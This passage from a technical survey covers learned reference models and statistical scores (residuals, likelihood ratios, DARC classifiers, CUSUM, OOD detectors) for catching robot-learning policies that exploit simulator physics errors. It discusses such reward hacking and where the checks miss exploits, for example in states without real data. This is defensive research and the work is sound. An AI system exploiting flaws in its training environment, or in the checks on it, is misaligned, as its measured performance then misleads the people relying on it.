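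SimGAN keeps the engine's equations but replaces the constants for friction, bounciness and motor strength with the outputs of a neural network that takes the robot's state as input. This allows a motor to get weaker at high speed, for example. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to tell simulated trajectories from real ones, while the first is trained to make them harder to tell apart. The discriminator classifies one trajectory at a time, so engineers don't need to pair each simulated run with a real run of the same policy. According to Google Research, less than ten minutes of data was enough to adapt two robots to a soft floor. The team had little access to robots in 2020, so this "real" data came from a second simulator.

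SimGAN could reveal a grasp that depends on too much friction or a jump that depends on too much bounce. Google Research says the engine's equations make the simulation obey laws such as conservation of energy, but that is true only as far as the engine solves them correctly. If the engine misses a contact or adds energy during integration, SimGAN has the same error and the check won't find it.

ASAP trains a network that takes the state and the command and outputs a correction to the command. Training rewards the network when the simulated robot stays close to the recorded motion of the real robot. If the simulated motors are too strong, the network learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot can no longer make jumps that are impossible for the real one. A checker could use these corrections to find jumps that depend on the excess strength.

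Gao and colleagues compared this approach with an added correction, using a second simulator in place of reality. They replayed recorded commands and measured how far the body parts ended up from their recorded positions. After one second, the average error was 81 mm without any correction, 68 mm with the added correction and 38 mm with the corrected command. After a quarter of a second, the added correction had the largest error, 24 mm against about 20 mm for the other two. However, it predicted posture best, meaning the positions of the body parts relative to the hips. The better form for a checker therefore depends on whether an exploit would show up in the robot's posture or in its movement through space.

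### Modelling only the motors

Hwangbo and colleagues learned even less of the physics from data. They used an ordinary physics engine for the rigid links and contacts, and trained a small network, called an actuator network, to predict each motor's torque. Its inputs are the joint's speed and distance from its target angle, now and at two moments in the previous 0.02 seconds.

On held-out recordings, the network's average error was 0.74 N m, compared with 3.55 N m for a model that assumes an ideal motor, which delivers any torque instantly. When trained policies drove the robot, the errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74 N m, presumably because the policies moved the joints in ways the sine waves had not covered.

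A checker could feed the joint movements from a simulated run into the network and compare its torques with the simulator's. If the simulator used ideal motors, the typical difference would be about six times the network's error. This comparison alone doesn't identify the exploit, because every policy in that simulator would stand out, whether or not it depends on instant torque. The dependence can be severe, since policies trained with ideal motors, or with a motor model the team had hand-tuned for more than a week, fell on the real robot before completing a single step.

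A motor model cannot detect an agent passing through a wall, the flying can, or the energy that a body gains by sinking into the floor, because the motors can work normally in all three cases.

The need for torque sensors limits the method. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) reports that actuator networks are spreading only slowly beyond four-legged robots. In 2025, Fey and colleagues introduced the Unsupervised Actuator Net (UAN), which needs no torque measurements. Training starts the simulated arm in a recorded state and replays up to 20 seconds of recorded torques, while the network adds a correction at every step. The right correction is unknown, so the network learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the simulated joint angles stay to the recorded ones.

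The paper presents the UAN partly as a defence against reward hacking, by which it means policies exploiting imperfections in the simulation. To test this, the team trained policies to throw a ball as far as possible in six versions of the simulator, then ran them on the real arm. The UAN policy threw furthest, and its real throws came closest to its simulated ones. Policies from two other versions, one with an actuator network based on motor current and one with fitted friction settings, made promising throws in simulation that transferred less well. The policy from the unmodified simulator never released the ball on the real arm. This is good evidence that correcting the simulated motors removes something that policies would otherwise exploit, although the team did not identify individual exploits in the simulated throws.

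The correction covers only the arm's motors, so a UAN would not reveal an error in simulated contact. When the arm threw a ball from the back of a four-legged robot, the real ball flew slightly further than the simulated one, and the team suspected that the contact between the ball and its bucket was simulated inaccurately.

Contact-UAN extends the method to a walking humanoid and trains on 6.5 minutes of walking. It changes the joints' target angles but not the contact solver. The clearest evidence about exploits comes from jumping. The team first trained policies to copy a reference jump, and these worked on the real robot whether or not they were trained with the correction. The team then trained them further to jump as high as possible. The policy trained with the correction jumped higher and landed stably, while the one trained without it failed on landing. Fey and colleagues say this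 is consistent with exploiting errors in the simulated motors. The result also fits the idea that optimisation enlarges small errors, since the failure appeared only once the reward favoured height.

| Reference model | Learned part | Real data | Could reveal | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic World Model | The whole next state | None in the released recording, which comes from a simulator | Sudden launches and unrealistic joint motion | Walking through walls; false alarms likely in new states |
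| Marble maze | Friction settings and an added correction | A few minutes | A marble rolling with the wrong friction | Engine errors in states outside the recording |
| SimGAN | Friction, bounciness and motor strength | None; under ten minutes from a second simulator | Grasps or jumps that need too much friction or bounce | Missed contacts and integration errors |
| ASAP | Changes to joint commands | 100 motions, for the ankles only | Jumps that need excess motor strength | Objects that move without the robot touching them |
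| ANYmal actuator network | Motor torque | Under four minutes | Instant or excessive torque | Passing through walls; energy from contacts |
| UAN and Contact-UAN | Corrections to torques or target angles | About six minutes | Motions that real motors cannot produce | Passing through walls; energy from contacts |

### Training for one step or for many

Engineers usually train a forward model by asking it to predict each recorded state from the one before. The loss is the total squared error:

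L_1 = Σ_t ‖s_{t+1} − f(s_t, a_t)‖²

Multi-step training also starts from a recorded state, but it feeds each prediction back in as the next input. With ŝ_t = s_t, the model computes

ŝ_{t+k+1} = f(ŝ_{t+k}, a_{t+k})

and the loss adds up the errors over H steps:

L_H = Σ_t Σ_{k=1…H} ‖s_{t+k} − ŝ_{t+k}‖²

A model trained on one-step prediction receives only true states as inputs during training. When it later runs on its own predictions, each small error changes the next input, and the model has not been trained to correct for these errors.

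Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, tested this for the Robotic World Model in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, published in November 2026. Singh rebuilt the network and trained it on the ten 20-second recordings that the original developers had released. The evidence is limited to one robot trotting on flat ground. The recordings come from a simulator and amount to about 0.13% of the original model's training data, and Singh ran nothing on hardware.

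Singh compared 8-step training with teacher forcing, in which the network predicts the same steps but receives the true state before each one. Each recording served once as the test data. Teacher forcing had 10% less error than 8-step training one step ahead, but 1.5 times as much after 24 steps, or about half a second. It had twice as much error after 100 steps and five times as much after 368 steps, when 8-step training had less error on all ten recordings. Over two seconds, the predicted joint angles were off by 7.0° with teacher forcing and 3.4° with 8-step training.

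To find out why, Singh started two copies of a model from almost identical states and measured how the gap between them changed. In models trained to predict one step ahead, the gap grew exponentially at a rate of 0.61 per second, so a small error becomes e^(0.61 × 2) ≈ 3.4 times as large in two seconds. In models trained to predict eight steps ahead, the gap shrank at 0.43 per second, so about 42% of the error remains after two seconds.

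A checker that scores each transition separately starts every prediction from a simulated state, so it needs only one-step accuracy, which is slightly better with one-step training. Longer predictions can help detect slow exploits. If the simulator holds an object in a two-finger pinch that should slip, the one-step residual is small, but a reference model that runs for half a second from the start of the grasp should predict that the object falls. Multi-step training lowers one-step accuracy by about 10% but improves longer predictions by much more, so it is the safer choice for a checker that uses both one-step and longer predictions.

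Longer training horizons don't always help. Gao and colleagues found that the ASAP correction predicted recorded motion best when trained on 1.5-second stretches, but that policies trained with the correction performed best when it had been trained on 1-second stretches.

### How far to trust the model's uncertainty

A checker needs to know when its own reference model is unreliable. The usual approach is to train several models on the same data and measure how much they disagree. If M models predict the values μ_1 to μ_M for one number in the next state, their mean and disagreement are

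μ̄ = (1/M) Σ_m μ_m

σ = √( (1/M) Σ_m (μ_m − μ̄)² )

Suppose five models predict that a joint will be at 10.0°, 10.1°, 10.2°, 10.3° and 10.4°. The mean is 10.2° and the standard deviation, σ, is about 0.14°. σ should be small where the data determine the answer and larger where they don't. RWM-U, the follow-up to the Robotic World Model, computes σ from five output layers, called heads, that share one network, and uses it to penalise policies that enter uncertain states.

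An uncertainty estimate σ can be good in two separate ways. It can rank predictions correctly, with larger values for larger errors, and it can have the right size. If errors are normally distributed and σ has the right size, 68% of outcomes fall within one σ of the prediction.

Singh tested the released RWM-U model on both counts. At 100 steps, the Spearman rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one σ. The released model may have been trained on the same recordings Singh used, in which case the results on new data could be worse.

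The model is overconfident partly because its five heads share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The released code also feeds the average prediction back to all five heads after every step, which erases their differences. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Five separately trained models were about twice as well calibrated as five heads on a shared network, but still far too confident.

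For a checker, the ranking of the σ values is more useful than their size. Singh had to multiply σ by 6.6 to cover 68% of outcomes one step ahead, so about a third of the predictions for ordinary walking missed by more than 6.6σ. A rule that flags anything beyond 3σ would constantly flag honest policies. Setting the threshold from the scores of honest runs avoids this problem, but each prediction length needs its own threshold because the multiplier rose to 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps.

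A separate multiplier for each length brought coverage within ten percentage points of the 68% target, but large errors were still more common than a normal distribution predicts. At 100 steps, 84% of outcomes fell within two σ, compared with 95% for a normal distribution. A checker that assumed normally distributed errors would still raise too many false alarms, because it flags extreme values.

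Each head also outputs its own estimate of the noise in its prediction, and this estimate is much worse. During training, the code draws a random sample around the prediction μ, with standard deviation σ_h, and penalises its squared distance from the true value y. If ε is standard normal noise, the expected penalty is

E[(μ + σ_h·ε − y)²] = (μ − y)² + σ_h²

This is smallest when σ_h is zero, however noisy the data. In the released model, the one-step prediction error was 1,827 times σ_h. RWM-U does not use σ_h, but a checker that scores transitions by −log p_ref needs a noise estimate. For a normal distribution, that score contains the term (y − μ)²/(2σ_h²), which should be about one half for an ordinary error but would be about 1.7 million with the released model's σ_h.

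Singh also tried to detect when the model's predictions become worse than assuming that nothing changes. One signal, based on whether the predicted joint angles matched the predicted joint speeds, scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another, based on how fast errors grow, scored 0.50, while counting the steps scored 0.64. Singh then used alarms to decide when to reset the model to the true state, but alarms based on the joint signal or the ensemble's disagreement did no better than resetting on a fixed schedule.

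These alarms were meant to catch errors in the learned model, not physics exploits. Their failure still matters for the check because a large residual can come from either a model error or an exploit. An engineer couldn't reliably use any of these alarms to tell when the reference model caused the residual at a particular step.

### Accuracy did not predict useful behaviour

In the audit, Singh trained policies inside 33 versions of the learned simulator and tested them in a MuJoCo model of the robot. Only eight versions produced policies that walked: the released model, two lightly compressed copies of it, and five copies with a small amount of extra training. Every policy trained in a simulator that Singh had trained from scratch fell or stood still.

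More data did not solve the problem. Singh trained one simulator on 6 million transitions from the same MuJoCo model used for testing. It predicted the MuJoCo model's next step more accurately than the released model did, but the policy trained inside it learned to end each imagined run after a single step. Singh later found two mistakes in how this simulator was trained, including too few passes over the data, so the result is weak evidence against large datasets.

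Singh trained 18 copies of the released model further on MuJoCo data. All 18 became more accurate at predicting one and eight steps ahead, but 13 no longer produced walking policies. At the original learning rate, 20 training steps were enough to cause this failure.

A checker only scores finished trajectories, so its reference model may work well enough even if nobody could train a policy inside it. But greater accuracy on recorded motion did not make these 13 copies reliable in the unfamiliar states where exploits are likely.

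A better test was to take a policy that already walked and run it inside each simulator. Ranking the released model and its 18 copies by how well this policy followed its speed commands gave roughly the same order as ranking them by how well their own policies walked, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Disagreement between the five heads during the same runs gave a slightly better ranking, at 0.84. Before using a reference model as a checker, engineers could test it the same way with a policy whose real behaviour they know. Singh warns that the test may only measure how far each copy has moved from the original.

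### Agents with no real counterpart

The hide-and-seek spheres and the wall-climbing robots in NERO have no real counterparts to record, so the candidate reference for them is a model trained on ordinary video, which shows how objects in general behave. A checker would render the simulated run as a video and measure the model's prediction error on it.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested this idea with V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. One network, the encoder E, turns video frames into lists of numbers that describe their content. Another, the predictor P, learns to fill in the description of hidden parts of a video. To measure surprise, the researchers show the model some frames and compare its prediction with the description of the frames that follow:

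surprise = ‖P(E(past frames)) − E(next frames)‖

This is a residual between descriptions instead of between positions and velocities. It ignores details that are hard to predict and unimportant, such as the exact texture of a surface. A comparable model that predicts pixels did barely better than untrained networks.

The tests use pairs of videos that are identical except for one impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. A pair counts as correct if the model's surprise is higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys test set, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel.

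The averages combine very different scores for different kinds of violation. On GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA scored 98% on whether objects have support and 75% on gravity, but it did not significantly beat untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects pass through each other. It might therefore detect a NERO robot rising with nothing beneath it but miss a ramp passing through a wall. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos. V-JEPA also handles only three to four seconds of video at a time and receives no information about actions, so it can't check whether a movement matches the force an agent applied.

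IntPhys 2 is a harder test with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that go out of view. In one scene, a ball rolls through a brick. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) reports that V-JEPA fell to 54%. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, the best of the eight models tested, while people scored 96.4%. On a separate set of videos with hidden answers, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% and people scored 92.4%. These scores date from August 2025, and newer models may do considerably better.

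Even a high score on pairs would not be enough for a checker, which usually has a single video and no corrected version to compare it with. Some scenes are harder to predict than others, so a high surprise value may come from a complicated background. For single videos, Garrido and colleagues got better results using the highest surprise than the average. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) found that the surprise of several V-JEPA models rises and falls in much the same way in possible and impossible videos, which makes comparisons of average surprise very sensitive to noise.

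The simulator also logs the exact positions and velocities that a video model has to infer from images. Direct tests for overlap and unexplained momentum would therefore detect ramps inside walls and box surfing more reliably than video models with these scores.

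## Scoring simulated transitions against real dynamics

To judge whether a residual is suspicious, the checker has to compare it with how much real motion varies in similar situations. A difference of 0.6 m/s may be ordinary for a bouncing object but suspicious for a robot that is standing still.

### The normalised residual

The simplest comparison divides the residual by the model's uncertainty. If the reference model predicts a value μ_ref with a standard deviation σ, the normalised residual is

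z = (s′_sim − μ_ref) / σ

Suppose the model has learned from recordings of real bounces and predicts that the 1 kg block, which hits the floor at 4 m/s, will rebound at 2 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s. A simulation without the exploit, but with a slightly too bouncy floor, gives 2.6 m/s, so z = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The simulation that misses the contact for one 20 ms step gives 8.9 m/s, so z = 6.9 / 0.4 ≈ 17. If the model's errors are normally distributed, only 1% of real bounces have a z above 2.58 or below −2.58. A threshold at 2.58 therefore passes the first simulation and flags the second.

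A robot's state contains many numbers, so the residual is a vector r, and a covariance matrix Σ describes how large the model's errors are and how they go together. The squared distance between simulation and prediction is

d² = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

With n numbers and a correct Σ, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, whose mean is n. Classical fault detection uses the same test on machines. A model predicts the sensor readings, and an alarm sounds when d² exceeds a threshold such as the 99th percentile of that distribution. This percentile is 6.6 (2.58 squared) for one number and 70 for the 45 numbers that the Robotic World Model predicts.

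The covariance matters because some combinations of errors are much less likely than others. Suppose the model tends to misjudge two joint speeds in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.9. If both simulated speeds are one standard deviation above the prediction, the squared Mahalanobis distance d² is about 1. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, d² is 20, well over the 99th percentile of 9.2 for two variables.

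Combining many numbers can also hide an exploit. If one of the 45 numbers is off by five standard deviations and the rest are normal, d² rises from about 45 to about 70, and the check detects the exploit only about half the time. Each number could instead be tested separately, with a threshold of 3.7 standard deviations to keep the overall false-alarm rate near 1%. This would detect the exploit nine times in ten.

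These scores depend on σ being the right size. If the block's model were as overconfident as the released RWM-U model was in its one-step predictions, its σ would be about 0.06 m/s instead of 0.4 m/s. The honest bounce would then have a z of about 10 and the exploit about 114. The textbook threshold would flag both, although a threshold set from honest runs could still separate them.

### The likelihood ratio

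Rare events also happen in reality, and the normalised residual flags them even when the simulator gets them right. Suppose people sometimes push a real robot, and the simulator pushes its robot just as hard and just as often. An unusually hard push produces a large z although nothing is wrong with the physics. The log-likelihood ratio avoids this by comparing how probable the transition is under both dynamics:

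ℓ = log p_ref(s′|s,a) − log p_sim(s′|s,a)

The hard push is equally improbable in the simulator and in reality, so ℓ is zero. If a transition is more likely in the simulator than in reality, ℓ is negative, and −ℓ can serve as the implausibility score. Summing ℓ over all steps gives the log of the probability ratio for the whole trajectory.

If the simulator's result for the block also varies randomly, with the same standard deviation as the reference model, ℓ at the simulator's average result is −z²/2. That is −1.1 for the legitimate bounce and about −149 for the exploit.

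Most physics engines have no such randomness, since the same state and action always produce the same next state. All the probability of p_sim then sits on a single point, and it has no density to put into the formula. An engineer could pretend that the simulated rebound has a small amount of normal noise, with standard deviation σ_sim. At the simulator's own result, the ratio becomes

ℓ = log(σ_sim / σ) − z²/2

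Every tenfold reduction in σ_sim lowers ℓ by 2.3 for each number in the state, or by about 104 for a state with 45 numbers. As σ_sim approaches zero, ℓ falls to minus infinity for every transition, including those that match reality perfectly.

If the pretended noise is the same everywhere, it shifts every score by the same amount, so the ratio ranks transitions the same way as log p_ref alone. The ratio is more useful than log p_ref only when the simulator has randomness of its own, such as random pushes, noisy motors or a friction coefficient that varies between runs.

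### Estimating the ratio with two classifiers

Both scores so far require a model that outputs probabilities or standard deviations, which are hard to estimate accurately. DARC, the method AIhub described, estimates the ratio without modelling the dynamics of either the real system or the simulator. It uses classifiers trained to predict which of the two a transition came from (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020, *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*).

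One classifier sees the whole transition and estimates P(real|s,a,s′). By Bayes' rule,

P(real|s,a,s′) = p_real(s′|s,a) · P(real|s,a) / p(s′|s,a)

where p(s′|s,a) is the probability of the next state in the two datasets combined. The same equation holds with "sim" in place of "real". Dividing one by the other removes p(s′|s,a):

P(real|s,a,s′) / P(sim|s,a,s′) = [p_real(s′|s,a) / p_sim(s′|s,a)] · [P(real|s,a) / P(sim|s,a)]

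The first bracket on the right is the ratio that the checker wants. The second depends only on how often each dataset contains that state and action, and another classifier, which doesn't see the next state, can estimate it. Taking logs and rearranging gives

Δr = log[P(real|s,a,s′) / P(sim|s,a,s′)] − log[P(real|s,a) / P(sim|s,a)]

Δr is so named because DARC adds it to the reward during training. Δr estimates log p_real − log p_sim, so −Δr is an implausibility score.

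The state-action classifier prevents false alarms in states that are rare in the real data. Suppose the physics is identical and the two datasets are equally large, but the simulated robot crouches in 1,000 transitions and the real robot in only 10. Any crouching transition is 100 times as likely to come from the simulator. The full classifier therefore gives log odds of −4.6 for "real", and a checker that used it alone would flag the crouch. The state-action classifier also gives −4.6, so the difference between the two is zero.

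Now suppose both datasets contain 500 transitions in which the robot drives into a wall at an angle. The real robot always stops, while the simulated one always slides. The state and action alone don't distinguish real transitions from simulated ones, so the log odds based on them are zero. When the input also includes the slide, the full classifier might assign "real" a probability of 0.1%, which gives log odds of −6.9. Subtracting zero leaves −6.9, so the checker flags the slide.

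This correction can hide exploits. If nobody has recorded a real robot hitting a wall, the state and action alone are enough to identify the simulator, and both classifiers assign it nearly all the probability. Observing the slide adds no information, so Δr can be close to zero and the exploit can go undetected. In DARC, the full classifier's output is the state-action classifier's output plus a learned term, which is Δr. When the state and action already identify the simulator, this term receives little training signal. A low −Δr is therefore evidence against an exploit only where real data exist.

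Both classifiers must also take the action as input. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this in a grid world where "up" and "down" had swapped effects in one square of the target. Under random actions, the robot moved up and down equally often in both versions. DARC solved the task in 80% of trials, while an earlier method whose classifier did not receive the action never solved it.

Deterministic simulators are a problem for classifiers too. If the simulated block always rebounds at exactly 2.600 m/s, a classifier can learn to recognise that number, even though a real rebound of 2.6 m/s would be unremarkable. Eysenbach and colleagues say DARC's main requirement is that the simulator be sufficiently random, and suggest adding noise or combining several simulators. They also add noise to the classifiers' inputs, mainly because a classifier can memorise the few real transitions. DARC performed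 worse with either too little or too much of this noise.

| Score | What it needs | Deterministic simulator | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised residual | A prediction and a correctly sized σ | Works | Flags rare events that the simulator gets right |
| Log-likelihood ratio | Probability densities for both dynamics | Undefined without added noise | Wrong densities, especially with many state variables |
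| Two classifiers (DARC) | Real and simulated transitions from similar states | Needs added noise | Misses exploits in states with no real data |

### What happened when DARC ignored its own score

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on four main tasks. In three, one of the robot's joints worked in the source simulator but received no torque in the target. The robots were an arm, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, and a four-legged robot called Ant. In the fourth task, HalfCheetah had a wall behind it in the target but not in the source. All the "real" environments were altered simulations, so the experiments don't show how well the classifiers work with sensor noise or with the many small errors a simulator makes when modeling a real robot.

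The experiment most relevant to detection used the robot arm. For the first 100,000 training steps, Δr was computed but not added to the task reward. Δr fell steadily as the arm learned to rely on the joint that was broken in the target, which means that it increasingly used movements the target would not reproduce. Its reward in the target did not improve during this period. Once Δr was added to the training reward, both Δr and the target reward rose. After about a million steps, Δr was close to zero, so the classifiers could no longer distinguish the arm's movements from those in the target.

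This is the closest published parallel to watching a physics exploit develop. The score fell, as it should, while the policy became more dependent on a feature of the simulator, and it recovered when training discouraged that dependence. But part of the initial fall could have come from classifier training. Untrained classifiers can't separate the two environments, so Δr starts near zero and may fall for any policy as the classifiers improve. Training a non-exploiting policy alongside this one would have shown how much of the fall came from the classifiers.

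The conditions also favoured detection. A joint that stops working changes the motion far more than a slightly wrong friction coefficient, and the team chose the joint whose loss most harmed a policy trained in the source. DARC also keeps collecting transitions from the target with the current policy, usually one for every ten from the source, so the classifiers had examples of the same policy in both environments. A checker with a fixed set of recordings would have no examples of a newly discovered exploit.

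Removing the state-action classifier made DARC perform considerably worse, as the crouching example would suggest. With both classifiers, DARC matched or exceeded the final performance of training directly in the target on three of the four tasks, using a fifth to a tenth as much target experience. In a separate test, a simulated humanoid received no task reward. Its source episodes always lasted 300 steps, while target episodes ended when it fell. The classifiers detected this difference, and the humanoid learned to stay upright for almost the whole episode. A missing rule for ending an episode can therefore affect the score in the same way as wrong physics.

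*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) later compared DARC with other methods on many more changes, such as different friction, gravity and limb sizes. No method was best everywhere. DARC was one of only two that did comparatively well with a robotic hand, but no method achieved a meaningful result when the target was a maze with a different layout. On one task where the target had half the friction, DARC did fairly well in the source but struggled in the target, even though its training reward included the plausibility score. These transfers were also between simulations, and the study measured the policies' rewards, so it doesn't give a detection rate for the classifiers.

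### How much reward a low score guarantees

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a link between plausibility and reward. Let ε be the average of −ℓ, added up over a whole simulated run, with the true real dynamics in place of p_ref. If R_max is the largest possible return, then the policy's expected returns in the simulator and in reality differ by at most

2 · R_max · √(ε/2)

(The return here includes the bonus for random actions that DARC's training method uses.) A small enough ε would therefore rule out a serious physics exploit.

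If returns lie between zero and R_max, the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.5, which over a 1,000-step run allows an average of only 0.0005 per step. With equal normal noise in both environments, ℓ averages −z²/2, where z is the shift between them in standard deviations, so the simulator would have to stay within about 0.03 standard deviations of reality at every step. A low score for each transition is therefore weak evidence that a whole run is free of exploits.

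DARC's guarantee for trained policies also assumes that anything that can happen in reality is possible in the simulator, and that the best policy for reality does nearly as well in the simulator. A checker doesn't need the first assumption, because it only scores transitions the simulator produced. The theory allows the simulator to produce transitions that can't happen in reality, which are the ones that matter for exploits.

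### Adding up small deviations

Suppose an integration error adds a little energy at every step and puts the simulated energy half a standard deviation above the model's prediction. With a threshold of 2.58, about 2% of these steps trigger an alarm, compared with 1% in an honest run. No single step gives the leak away. But, as with the two-finger pinch, the error always points in the same direction, so the checker can add the normalised residuals with their signs:

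Z_n = (z_1 + … + z_n) / √n

If an honest run's errors are independent and average zero, Z_n has a standard deviation of 1 however long the run is. With the leak, Z_n averages 0.5·√n, which is 5 after 100 steps and 10 after 400.

Keeping the signs makes the leak easier to detect. If a checker summed the squares instead, the total would average 400 for an honest run of 400 steps and 500 for the leaking one. The honest total has a standard deviation of about 28, so the leak would stand out by only 3.5 standard deviations instead of 10.

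A sum over the whole run is less useful when the exploit starts late. If the leak affects only the last 100 of 1,000 steps, Z_n averages just 1.6. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, handles this by discarding evidence from periods when nothing was wrong:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The allowance k is usually half the shift that engineers want to detect, which is 0.25 here. In a run without exploits, S_t tends to fall by 0.25 per step and stays near zero. During the leak, it rises by 0.25 per step. With an alarm level of 20, the leak triggers an alarm after about 77 steps on average. If errors are independent, a run without exploits triggers a false alarm only about once in 300,000 steps.

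The independence assumption is weak because a fixed reference model makes the same error whenever it receives the same state and action, and a walking robot returns to nearly the same states with every stride. If a stride takes 20 steps and the errors repeat exactly, 400 steps contain only 20 different errors, and the leak stands out by 0.5·√20 ≈ 2.2 standard deviations.

More generally, if ρ_k is the correlation between errors k steps apart, n steps contain about as much information as

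n_eff = n / (1 + 2·Σ_k ρ_k)

independent ones. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring steps and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, 400 steps are worth about 21. A checker that ignored this would also raise far too many false alarms. The standard deviation of Z_n would be 4.4 instead of 1, so a threshold of 3, meant to flag about one honest run in 700, would flag about one in four.

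*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System* (Gardille and Ahmad, 2023) tests a sum of this kind in CARLA, a driving simulator, with an agent that brakes for an obstacle. One network predicts the next state, and another predicts how large the first network's error should be in each situation. The detector averages the prediction errors, divides them by the expected size and uses a t-test to decide whether the average differs from zero.

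The researchers then made the car accelerate 10% harder, which sometimes made the agent hit the obstacle. The detector reached an AUC of 0.82, meaning that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Heavy rain at sunset, which made the vision system overestimate distances, gave an AUC of 0.93. The tests became significant only after about 50 steps, or five seconds of driving. Detecting a simulated motor that is 10% too strong would probably take a similar amount of data. Dividing by the expected error made the test more sensitive, but the t-test still assumes independent errors.

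Setting the threshold from whole runs avoids that assumption. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a detector for surgical robots whose threshold is the highest score across 19 successful runs. If a new successful run is comparable to the 19, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20. This holds however the steps within a run depend on each other. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) refines this with a threshold that changes during the run, based on how far whole runs deviate from the average one. Both methods work with either single-step or cumulative scores.

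The runs must still be comparable with each other. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reports that this type of threshold worked on a real two-armed robot even though the data did not meet that condition. Those failures did not come from a search for weaknesses in the model, so the result may not hold for a policy trained to exploit a simulator.

### Detectors of changed dynamics

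Several groups have built detectors for changes in how an agent's environment behaves after training. A typical detector learns a simulator's normal dynamics, then monitors the same policy after researchers alter the environment. An exploit check would instead learn from real-world data and monitor the simulator, but it can use the same scores. Coverage would be harder, because existing detectors train on recordings of the policy they monitor, while the real-world data may not include the behavior being checked.

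*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced a detector called PEDM. It trains five networks on runs of a policy, and each network predicts a mean and a variance for every number in the next state. PEDM then draws 200 possible next states from each network. Its score for a transition is the distance between the actual next state and the closest of these 1,000 predictions, so it accepts a transition if any one prediction is close enough.

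Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on four simulated robots by changing body masses, altering the motor commands or pushing the robot. The AUC was between 0.85 and 0.96 for severe changes, but between 0.47 and 0.58 for changes of about 1%, which is close to guessing. They consider this acceptable because such small changes barely affected the policies' rewards. That argument doesn't apply to exploits, since a search can find a policy that turns a small error into a large reward.

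They also compared four ways of computing a score from the same five networks. The AUCs below are for severe changes.

| Score | CartPole (5 state variables) | HalfCheetah (23) | Pusher (20) | Reacher (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the closest guess | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Probability density | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Probability of a result at least as extreme | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
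| Spread of the guesses | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The spread was the weakest score, probably because the networks often made the same wrong prediction with high confidence. Probability density did almost as well as distance with five state variables but clearly worse with 23. According to Haider and colleagues, when there are many variables, tiny prediction errors can make the density of a normal state extremely low.

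Detectors that only measured how common a state was did worse than guessing on some small changes. At the start of each run, the robot moved briefly from its initial position to a stable one. These movements were rare in the data, so the detectors scored them as more abnormal than the actual disturbance. DARC's state-action classifier corrects this same mistake.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine types of fault in LunarLander, a simulated landing craft. Many detectors' scores drifted during a run even when nothing was wrong. One detector appeared to reach an AUC of 0.90, but mostly because its scores were higher late in the run. Comparing each faulty step with the same step of a normal run reduced its AUC to 0.54. A cumulative test would accumulate this drift as evidence, so the checker should first subtract the average score of honest runs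 at each time step.

PEDM had the highest average AUC in this comparison, 0.87, but was slow to raise an alarm. With the threshold set at the highest score in normal data, PEDM took an average of 272 of the 334 available steps to exceed it. CUSUM had the lowest average AUC, 0.50, and was not the best detector even for gradual drift, the kind of fault that should suit it.

In November 2026, the same researchers published a larger comparison of fifteen detectors in six environments, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). The paper proposes a detector that combines a model predicting the next state with another predicting the previous one. The detector averaged an AUC of 0.96, against 0.92 for PEDM. A version with only the next-state model did just as well and raised alarms slightly sooner,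 so the paper recommends that version.

The recommended detector is close to the normalised residual. It estimates the covariance of the model's errors on normal data and scores each transition by its negative log-likelihood. Because the covariance is fixed, the score is half of d² plus a constant. The fixed covariance may also explain why scoring by density worked better here than for Haider and colleagues, whose networks had to predict a new variance for every state.

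Adjusting for the normal score at each time step raised the AUC by 0.009 and brought alarms forward by 16 steps. At a middle level of severity, averaging scores over the last 20 steps raised the AUC from 0.93 to 0.97 and delayed alarms by about four steps. Combining a dynamics model's scores over time therefore helped. The CUSUM detector in this comparison also combined evidence over time and did poorly, but its evidence was unusual states rather than prediction errors.

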